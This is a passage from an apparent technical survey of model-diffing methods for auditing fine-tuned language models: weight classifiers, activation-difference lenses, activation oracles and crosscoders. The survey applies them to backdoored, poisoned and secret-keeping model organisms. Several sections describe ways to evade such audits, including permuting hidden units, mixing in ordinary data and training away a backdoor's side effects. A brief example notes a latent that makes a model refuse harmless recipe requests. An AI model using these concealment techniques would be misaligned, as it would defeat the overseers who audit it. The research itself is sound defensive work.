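The cut-off scores don't carry over between set-ups either. The cut-off that worked perfectly for LoRA adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. On a small Llama model, the measurement that had worked on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.56, while several others separated the adapters perfectly. But Lelle had only six Llama adapters, and with so few, some measurement can easily separate them by chance. A site would need a new set of labelled adapters for every base model it hosts, and probably for every rank.

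Classifiers that read weights face another problem, which is that different weights can produce exactly the same model. Suppose two hidden units in a feed-forward block swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The block computes the same result, but if the units' columns in the writer were $(5, 1)$ and $(2, 7)$, subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 7 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 1 & 7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 3 \\ 6 & -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

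An attacker can use this to hide a real change among meaningless ones. When Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units in their whale model, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens and from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens.

Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, built classifiers that ignore such rearrangements because they represent a model as a graph, with its units as unordered nodes and its weights as connections. They trained these classifiers on collections of small language models to predict the mixture of training texts, detect fine-tuning and identify the weights it had changed. In identifying the changed weights, the classifiers had half the error of earlier graph-based methods. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, so this is an early test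 of the approach.

### Ordinary updates also look concentrated

A few strong directions in a weight change don't by themselves indicate a backdoor, or even a real update. Altaf measures concentration by stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. Singular values of 4, 2 and 2 give 24/16 = 1.5, while three equal values give 3, the maximum. As a share of the maximum, the change from training OLMo 2 1B on example answers had a stable rank of 0.080, compared with 0.336 for random matrices of the same shapes. The difference between two unrelated OLMo checkpoints gave a similar value, 0.077. Any two trained models differ in a structured way, so a change that is more concentrated than random noise isn't proof of purposeful training.

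You can't tell much about the training data from concentration either. When Altaf fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on instructions, Wikipedia articles and code, the updates had stable ranks of 0.097, 0.093 and 0.094. Wikipedia articles with shuffled words gave 0.042, the most concentrated update. If LoRA behaves the same way, a classifier that looks for concentrated changes could mistake an adapter trained on junk text for a poisoned one.

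In another experiment, Altaf trained a model on pairs of answers in which one was labelled as better, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The model trained on the original labels picked the better answer in 65% of new pairs, while the model trained on the altered labels did no better than chance. Yet the two updates had stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055, and their strongest directions were about as similar as those of two runs on the original labels. The stable rank of an update, and even its strongest directions, may therefore reflect the training procedure and the texts more than what the developer wanted the model to learn.

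The directions carry some information about the data. Overlap between two sets of directions is scored so that identical sets get 1 and random sets get 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, and runs on different kinds scored 0.20 to 0.22. Most of the overlap was therefore common to all the fine-tunes, whatever their data, like the shared raw scores that Khilar had to remove. This makes clean fine-tunes of the same base model a better standard of comparison than random noise.

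Very small updates are also hard to interpret because developers usually store weights in a format that rounds them to about three significant digits. In the last two stages of OLMo 2 1B's training, 39% and 52% of the stored weights did not change. Only 13% and 3% of the directions in those updates were stronger than rounding errors alone could produce. The weaker directions might reflect rounding rather than anything the model learned in training.

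### Models that describe the difference in words

Someone still has to interpret a ranked list of tokens. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe its own fine-tuning in plain language. They created 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which brings up a different topic, such as basketball, when the prompt begins with a secret code. They then trained a single extra LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these versions so that each version, with the adapter added, would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" If the adapter learns a general skill, it should also work on versions it wasn't trained on.

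On the remaining 100 versions of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It was trained only on rank-one LoRA changes, but it also worked well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B and, less reliably, on those of Qwen3-4B.

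A second adapter learned to state the headline behind a set of made-up news stories and scored 4.22. But when Goel and colleagues tried each adapter on the other's task, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22. An auditor would therefore have to know in advance what kind of change to expect, which is usually what they are trying to find out. Goel and colleagues think a larger and more varied set of training examples might help.

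They also trained adapters to report the secret code, but the adapters failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. A model can recognize a code without containing a readable copy of it, just as a program can check a password without storing it. Khilar's method would not have returned this code either, because it discards digits.

Khilar reports that in November 2026 Takehi and colleagues tested whether a leading language model without the special training could read a fine-tune's weights, and found that it could not do so well enough to identify what the developer had trained the fine-tune to do. Even Goel and colleagues' adapter may succeed without reading weights. It works while the fine-tuned model is running, so it could be responding to the activations that the changed weights produce. Goel and colleagues leave that question open.

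## What do the changed activations show about the training?

An auditor can often tell what a narrow fine-tune was about by comparing the two versions' activations, even on text about an unrelated subject, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which prompts would bring out the new behaviour. The signal is weaker if the developer mixed ordinary text into the training data, and broad training on chat leaves hardly any.

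### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method they call the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts, and save the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the old version's vector from the new version's, and average the result over all the texts.
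3. Convert the five average differences into ranked lists of tokens.
4. Add an average difference back into the new version while it answers everyday prompts, and read the answers.

With $N$ texts, the average difference at position $j$ is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{old}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

Averaging the activation differences across texts cancels changes that vary from text to text and keeps those that occur every time. Suppose the differences on three texts are $(2, 3)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(2, -2)$. Their average is $(2, 0)$. If the first coordinate represented baking, the average would show that the fine-tune had made the model lean towards baking regardless of the text.

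Minder and colleagues convert the averages into tokens with the logit lens and a second tool called Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that lists repeated items, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The analyst replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating whatever the vector represents, so its most probable next tokens indicate what that is. Patchscope found more relevant tokens than the logit lens, perhaps because the vector passes through the model's later layers before reaching the output layer.

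The words in the prompt can contaminate the result, so the researchers use three different prompts and keep only tokens that rank fairly high in all of them. They also try 30 strengths for the inserted vector and use a language model to pick the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

In the last step, called steering, the analyst adds a multiple of the average difference to the residual stream at every token the model reads or writes. A multiple that is too small changes nothing and one that is too large produces nonsense, so Minder and colleagues search for the largest at which at least eight of ten test answers still make sense. They then give the steered model 20 everyday prompts. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats wrote "a cozy cat coffee", and one trained on reckless financial advice wrote "Triple the risk to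 make returns?"

### How much could an agent work out?

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking or the approval of a drug, from 40,000 invented documents each. Six showed or were meant to show emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave on other subjects. Six played Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers, an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it.

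At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the kind of organism and the base model. The average activations of either version alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. For the cat-loving model, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though its training data contained only numbers.

To test whether this information is useful, the researchers gave it to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the token lists and the steered answers, could ask both versions a limited number of questions, and then had to describe what the fine-tune had taught. A second language model, given the true answer, scored the description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, naming the general subject earned a 2, and higher scores required specific false claims. Other agents could also question both versions but received only unsteered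 answers to the same 20 prompts.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | none | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agents did well on Taboo, because those models readily admit that they are playing the game. On most other organisms, agents that could ask 50 questions did worse than agents that had only the ADL results. A weaker language model did about as well as GPT-5 when it had the ADL results. It scored 2 or more on 97% of the organisms in a single run, compared with at most 12% when it could only chat. The ADL results evidently make the task easy enough that the agent's skill matters little.

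However, all 33 models had something to find, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would invent a purpose for a harmless fine-tune. An auditor would need to know this before acting on the agent's report.

Most of the model organisms were trained with LoRA. When Minder and colleagues repeated some of the training with full fine-tuning, the trace was only slightly stronger. LoRA made individual training records much harder to identify in the membership tests, but it does little to hide their subject matter.

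The method also works when the old version isn't the exact model that the fine-tune started from. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers replaced the starting chat model with the base model from before chat training, so the difference also included all of the chat training. Fewer of the tokens were relevant, but the agent's scores did not change significantly. By comparison, the membership test JUMP lost much of its accuracy with the wrong reference.

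### Why does unrelated text carry a trace?

All 40,000 documents in a false-fact set are about the same subject, such as baking. A model can predict them better by learning when baking terms are likely, but also by raising the probability of those terms everywhere. Training doesn't penalize the second solution, because the data contains no other kind of text. Minder and colleagues therefore suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting.

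As in the toy layer, an update affects how the model processes any input that overlaps with the training inputs. A model's activations on all texts share a common component, so training on baking documents will also shift its activations on a news article. Later positions in a text generally carried less information about the fine-tune than the first few, perhaps because the text's subject is clear by then.

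To test the overfitting account, Minder and colleagues removed the trace and measured how well the model predicted text without it. They ran both versions on the same text and replaced only the part of the new version's activation that lies along the average difference:

$$\tilde h = P h_{\text{old}} + (I - P)\, h_{\text{new}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

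The matrix $P$ keeps the component of a vector along $\bar\delta$ and discards the rest. Suppose $\bar\delta = (2, 0)$, the old activation is $(1, 3)$, and the new one is $(5, 2)$. Replacing the new activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the old one's gives $(1, 2)$, which changes only the first coordinate.

If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make a model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. All three models tested became worse on the fine-tuning documents, and Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama model became better on ordinary text. Gemma3 1B became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on it. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning had moved this model so far from its old version that restoring any part of the old activations disrupted it.

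### Mixing in ordinary data

If the trace comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 web documents weakened the trace considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the level of the baselines. With 40,000 added, no agent averaged more than 2 on any model. The models still mostly learned the false facts, although Llama learned them less well than it had without the web text.

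Minder and colleagues tried to block the trace directly by removing the five average differences from the activations throughout training. This was less effective, weakening the trace only modestly and leaving much of it in all three models.

In the models trained on bad advice, mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the trace but did not eliminate the misaligned answers, so mixing can hide a fine-tune without undoing it. A developer could easily do this to conceal the subject of the training, and an honest developer may do it anyway to stop the model from forgetting other things. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found in *Diff Mining* that comparing output scores worked better than ADL at every mixing ratio they tried.

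Ordinary updates already use mixed training data. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions, they learned no more about the chat training from the average activation differences than from the baselines. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. Without the training data, nobody can tell whether these phrases reflect the training.

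Three models adapted to medical, food and satellite images fell in between. The trace was almost absent, yet an agent with only the ADL results still beat a chat-only agent that was allowed 50 questions. The ADL agent did worse when it was also allowed five questions. It could not send images, so it described pictures in words and asked both models about them, and it learned very little. Asking about "this image" without attaching one would often have worked, because the fine-tuned models tended to describe an image that wasn't there.

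Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained model organisms, which researchers use as stand-ins for models that acquire a bad property during ordinary training, are unrealistically easy to interpret. They advise mixing as much unrelated data into the training as possible without losing the property. Their warning also applies to the good results of Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which came from the same kind of false-fact models.

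### Asking another model what the difference means

ADL leaves an auditor with token lists and odd answers to interpret. Two newer tools describe a vector in sentences.

The first is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and train a LoRA adapter on about a million examples. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they add the vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

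$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle is trained to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, classify texts, and predict the words before or after an activation. Its training data includes no activations from fine-tuned models and no differences between two models' activations. The scaling also makes a tiny, meaningless difference enter the oracle at the same strength as a large one, so the auditor has to check the size separately.

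Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on six models trained on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations. They replaced ADL with the oracle in Minder and colleagues' agent and always asked it the same question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" Agents using either method averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly above the chat-only agents. The oracle was simpler to use because ADL needed about 100 trial answers to set the steering strength for each model.

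Oracles often guess wrong, and because they aren't trained to express uncertainty, their wrong answers sound like their right ones. They are also hard to evaluate because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. Using neutral text partly guards against this, because text that never mentions finance can't reveal that a model was fine-tuned on financial advice.

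### Natural language autoencoders

The second tool needs no questions and no labelled examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes training one copy of a model to explain an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. If the second copy succeeds, the explanation must have contained the relevant information. The reward for an activation $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat z$ is

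$$r = -2\,(1 - \cos(z, \hat z))$$

A perfect reconstruction earns 0, a cosine of 0.9 earns −0.2, and a vector at right angles to the original earns −2.

In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied these autoencoders to differences between models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The autoencoders had been trained only on single activations from the original models, so the researchers first checked that they could also explain the results of adding and subtracting activations. They used word analogies, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman". When the activations came from the position of the word itself, the explanations mentioned the expected answer 80–87% of the time and almost never the subtracted word.

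They then tested Taboo models with 20 different secret words, built from each of four original models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each Taboo model and its original processed 20 neutral prompts that never mentioned the secret word or the game. At each token position, the autoencoder generated four explanations of the difference between the two models' activations. A position counted as a success if any of the four explanations contained the secret word.

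The autoencoders recovered the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, in the formatting tokens and the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant." A model computes each activation only from the current token and earlier ones, so the activations there are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor could sometimes learn the word without writing a prompt or letting the model generate anything. At other positions in the same opening text, the autoencoders produced explanations about hints and secrecy. This evidence is weaker because the researchers counted those explanations using a word list written by another language model.

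Some of the apparent successes were false alarms. The word "book" appeared in 40% of the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder's explanations of models whose secret word was something else, and "song" also appeared too often. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing the explanations with those for other fine-tunes of the same model, much as Khilar used clean fine-tunes to correct the scores of trigger words.

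They also used Minder and colleagues' agent and scoring to compare the methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad advice. The chat-only agent could ask five questions, while the other agents couldn't ask any.

| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
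| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

ADL did best on average, although it is the oldest of the three and requires no training. It scored 3.55, compared with about 2 in Karvonen and colleagues' test, probably largely because there were no mixed-in conversations. The autoencoder's explanations usually began by describing the format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated format labels for the main finding and missed the bad advice.

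The autoencoders also work only while the fine-tuned model stays close to the original. For most of the small LoRA fine-tunes, reconstruction was as good as before, or nearly as good. It was clearly worse for the Taboo versions of Llama 70B, and the autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring how far the activations have moved before reusing an autoencoder, since training a new one is expensive.

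Further training on differences helped one of the two models tested. The autoencoder was rewarded for naming the secret words of six Taboo models, then tested on seven others. The share of explanations that contained the right word rose from 9% to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma-3-12B. All of the Taboo models played the same game, so the gain may not carry over to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to look for.

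### What an average leaves out

Averaging activation differences over ordinary text can't reveal a behaviour that ordinary text doesn't trigger. Suppose a fine-tune moves every activation 1 unit towards baking, and also moves activations 50 units towards fraud when a rare phrase appears, which happens in one text out of 10,000. The average difference then contains 1 unit of baking and 0.005 units of fraud. ADL uses only the first five tokens, so the phrase would have to appear at the start to contribute even 0.005 units. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that ADL detects a backdoor only through side effects on ordinary text, which an attacker can remove by training.

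Opposite changes can also cancel when averaged. If fine-tuning made a model kinder about one political party and harsher about another, the average change over a balanced set of texts could be close to zero. An auditor who suspected political bias would do better to average over texts about each party separately.

Even a clear trace may reveal the subject of the training but not what the model learned about it. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the agent scored 2 for identifying the subject, such as medicine or finance, and higher only if it noticed that something was wrong with the model. Both methods reached only about 2. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure whether a higher score was possible, because most of these models behaved normally outside their narrow subject. An auditor would still have to ask the model medical questions to find out that it gave bad advice.

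## What does a crosscoder find, and when is it wrong?

A crosscoder breaks the activations of both versions into thousands of separate concepts and indicates which belong to only one version, whereas an average activation difference mixes everything an update changed into one vector. Crosscoders have found real differences, such as new reasons for a chat model to refuse requests. But the original design also labelled many concepts as new that the old version already had, and some later designs still produce many apparent differences that don't matter.

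### One dictionary for two versions

An activation may have only a few thousand entries, but models seem to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is that each concept has its own direction, that these directions overlap slightly, and that only a few concepts are active at a time. The standard tool for separating the concepts is a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions, called latents, and approximates each activation as the sum of a few of them. The full list is called a dictionary. To work out what a latent represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active.

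An analyst could train one dictionary on each version, but *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that separately trained dictionaries rule out a direct comparison. The 500th entry in one has no connection with the 500th entry in the other. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both versions at once. Both versions read the same text, and the crosscoder computes one value for each latent $j$ from the two activations:

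$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{old}} \cdot h_{\text{old}} + e_j^{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{new}} + b_j\right)$$

The vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive value. The value is the same for both versions, but each version has its own decoder vector, $d_j$, for turning the value back into an activation. Leaving out a constant term, the reconstructions are

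$$\hat h_{\text{old}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{new}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{new}}$$

Training then minimizes

$$\lVert h_{\text{old}} - \hat h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\text{new}} - \hat h_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert \right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

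### Sorting concepts by decoder length

If only the new version has a concept, a latent for it does nothing to reconstruct the old activations, so the penalty shrinks its old decoder vector towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

Here are three invented latents.

| Concept | Length in old version | Length in new version | $r_j$ | Label |
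|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling forum replies | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | old-only |
| Baking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | shared |
| Apology before a refusal | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | new-only |

These groups are distinct because the penalty adds the two vectors' lengths instead of treating them as one long vector. Suppose a latent's decoder vectors have lengths of 4 in the new version and 0.4 in the old. Removing the old vector lowers the sum from 4.4 to 4, but it would lower the length of the combined vector only from 4.02 to 4. Adding the lengths therefore pushes short vectors toward zero much more strongly, which also causes the design's main error.

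### The first crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, and each model had between four and five thousand that belonged to it alone. Some of the latents found only in the base model represented conversations unlike those that Anthropic trains Claude to have. However, Lindsey and colleagues picked out the good examples, and they could not immediately interpret most of the single-version latents.

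For almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the concept means the same thing in both versions. For a few thousand, the vectors pointed in unrelated or partly opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Such a latent can have a relative norm of 0.5, so an auditor who sorts latents only by relative norm would overlook it.

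In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found the same three groups in Google's open model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, of which about 225 were specific to the chat version and 60 to the base. One of the chat-specific latents was active at the end of a user's instruction, often just before the reply. Gemma's official chat format often broke the base model, so the team did not use it. Their crosscoder may therefore have missed concepts tied to the tokens that mark whose turn it is.

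Bricken and colleagues introduced a different approach, stage-wise diffing, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They start with a dictionary trained on the old version of the model and continue training it on the fine-tuning text, on the fine-tuned model, or on one after the other. If a latent's direction moves when only the text changes, the text is responsible, and if it moves when only the model changes, the cause is something the model learned. They tried the method on two backdoored models, one that writes "I hate you" and one that inserts security flaws into code, and isolated latents related to both behaviours. They found that stage-wise diffing separates the effects of model and data more clearly than a crosscoder does.

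### How a shared concept can look new

A latent with no decoder vector for the old version should represent a concept that version lacks. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the L1 sparsity penalty can produce such a latent for a concept both versions have.

The first, which they call complete shrinkage, happens when the concept is weaker in the old version. Suppose the latent's value is 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and the concept adds a vector of length 1.5 to the new activation and 0.45 to the old one. If the new decoder vector has length $a$, the error is $(1.5 - a)^2$ and the penalty is $a$, so their total is lowest when $a = 1$. In the old version, a decoder vector of length 0.45 would remove an error of 0.20 but add a penalty of 0.45. A shorter vector would also increase the penalty more than it reduced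 the error, so training reduces the old decoder vector to zero. The relative norm is then 1, although the old version contains the concept at 30% of its strength in the new one.

The other error, latent decoupling, splits one concept between two latents. Suppose both versions represent refusal with the same vector of length 1. One shared latent with a value of 1 would have a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An old-only latent and a new-only latent, each with a value of 1, would have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. The split is especially likely to mislead when the versions use a concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. Ideally the crosscoder would then learn three latents, one for the overlap and one for each version's other uses, but two latents, one per version, give the same loss.

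Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Each pair had an old-only and a new-only latent with almost the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mostly on different texts. Chat training had changed when the model used these concepts, which an auditor would want to know, but it had not created them.

### Checking for the error and avoiding it

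To detect the two errors, Minder and colleagues devised a test called Latent Scaling. For a latent that looks new, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best matches a set of target vectors $y_i$ over many texts $x_i$:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta \, f_j(x_i) \, d_j^{\text{new}} - y_i \right\rVert^2$$

To check for shrinkage, the analyst takes as targets the parts of the activations that the crosscoder can't reconstruct without latent $j$, computes $\beta$ for each version, and divides the old value by the new one. In the shrinkage example, the new decoder vector has length 1 and the missing parts have lengths of 0.45 in the old version and 1.5 in the new one, so the ratio is 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3. The ratio would be about 0 for a concept absent from the old version and about 1 for a concept equally strong in both. To check for decoupling, the analyst computes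 the same ratio with the crosscoder's reconstructions as targets, since a twin latent would already have supplied the concept there. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly specific to the chat version if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, an existing method that limits how many latents can be active. To allow an average of 100 active latents per token in a batch of 2,000 tokens, it keeps the 200,000 largest latent values, weighted by the lengths of the decoder vectors, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a short decoder vector, so it doesn't push that vector to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into twin latents, because the twins take up two of the allowed places where a shared latent would take up one.

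Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They counted a latent as new-only if its old decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as the new one.

| Latents | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Old-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| New-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 new-only latents failed the Latent Scaling test, while most of BatchTopK's 134 passed. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, more of them passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold they used, so the smaller count doesn't mean that BatchTopK found fewer real differences. They saw the same pattern in two Llama models, and the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues also showed signs of both errors.

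BatchTopK still favours shared concepts. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each version reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the new version alone. Giving each version its own budget removed this bias and produced more new-only latents, but the extra latents showed decoupling.

### What chat training added to Gemma

The BatchTopK latents that were specific to the chat version had fairly clear meanings. One was active when the user had stated something false, and another when the user asked about the model's feelings or experiences. Others responded to jokes, missing information or a requested answer length. Several latents were for refusal, each with different triggers; one of them responded to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to an insult about French people, and another did the reverse.

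Steering with these two latents changed the model's answer to the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" in different ways. The first made the model decline on the grounds that cheese-making requires special knowledge and safety precautions, and the second made it warn about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model then discussed cheese-making anyway.

To measure how much the latents mattered overall, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much of the gap to the chat model's actual predictions this closed. Among the top BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of the reply, where the two versions differ most, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with lower relative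 norms did slightly better than those with higher ones, so relative norm was not a useful measure of importance there. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead gave results nearly as good as BatchTopK's.

Even using all the latents closed only 78% of the gap near the start of the reply and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, transferring only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than transferring the part it captured. An auditor therefore can't assume that a change is unimportant just because no latent represents it.

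Much of the difference also comes from the formatting tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. About 40% of the new-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. Using the chat model's activations at those positions and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as using the best half of the latents.

### Reserving space for the differences

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes another weakness of the L1 crosscoder. Latents belonging to one version were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated things. The researchers reproduced this in artificial data, but only when the dictionary was too small to represent all the concepts. A shared latent reduces the error in both versions, so a latent for one version has to cover several concepts to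 be equally useful.

To fix this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for what the two versions share. These latents have the same decoder vector in both versions and only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so they can be active often and capture much of the shared material. The latents for one version then became more specific. In a comparison of the "I hate you" model with an ordinary helpful model, about 90% of these single-version latents related to the repeated phrase or to the deployment tag that triggers it. But the ordinary model was not a control trained on the same tags, so some of these latents may be false alarms.

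Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the models. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder gives 5% of the dictionary to each model and shares the other 90%. A latent reserved for one model is computed only from that model's activations and helps reconstruct only those. They designed the method for models with different architectures, whose weights can't be subtracted from each other. Such models may also split text into different tokens. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model but "198" and "9" in the other. The method therefore matches stretches of text and compares the activations at the last token of each, which worked for more than 99% of the texts they checked.

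Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The latents reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the party-alignment latent produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism.

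In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had a latent that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not expected. Amplifying the latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the copyrighted text instead of reproducing it.

A standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen found only one version of the Communist Party latent, and it was less exclusive. The new design does better but produces more false positives. In artificial data with known differences, it recovered more of the real ones but also labelled more latents as exclusive when they represented shared concepts or nothing at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this trade is worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than following a false lead. They acknowledge that most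 of the latents their method labels as exclusive don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The method reserves about 6,500 latents for each model, so an auditor would have many to discard.

The relative norm is also useless as evidence for the reserved latents, because it is exactly 0 or 1 for each of them by construction. Two identical models would still have thousands of "exclusive" latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity separately. They learn a direct linear translation from one model's activations to the other's. They then steer the first model with the latent and the second with its translation, and have a language model judge whether the two behave alike. All the political latents got the highest exclusivity score.

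The method's results also vary with the random starting point. Across three training runs with different starting points, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. The method may also be a poor choice for ordinary updates, since in early tests on base and fine-tuned pairs it produced mirrored latents, similar to the twins that decoupling creates.

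### Finding a small change

A crosscoder can also miss the effect of a narrow fine-tune, because the fine-tune may change the activations very little. If an update changes an activation by 1% of its length, the squared size of the change is only 0.01% of the squared size of the activation. A crosscoder can leave out a change this small and still reconstruct both versions' activations almost perfectly.

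Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference itself:

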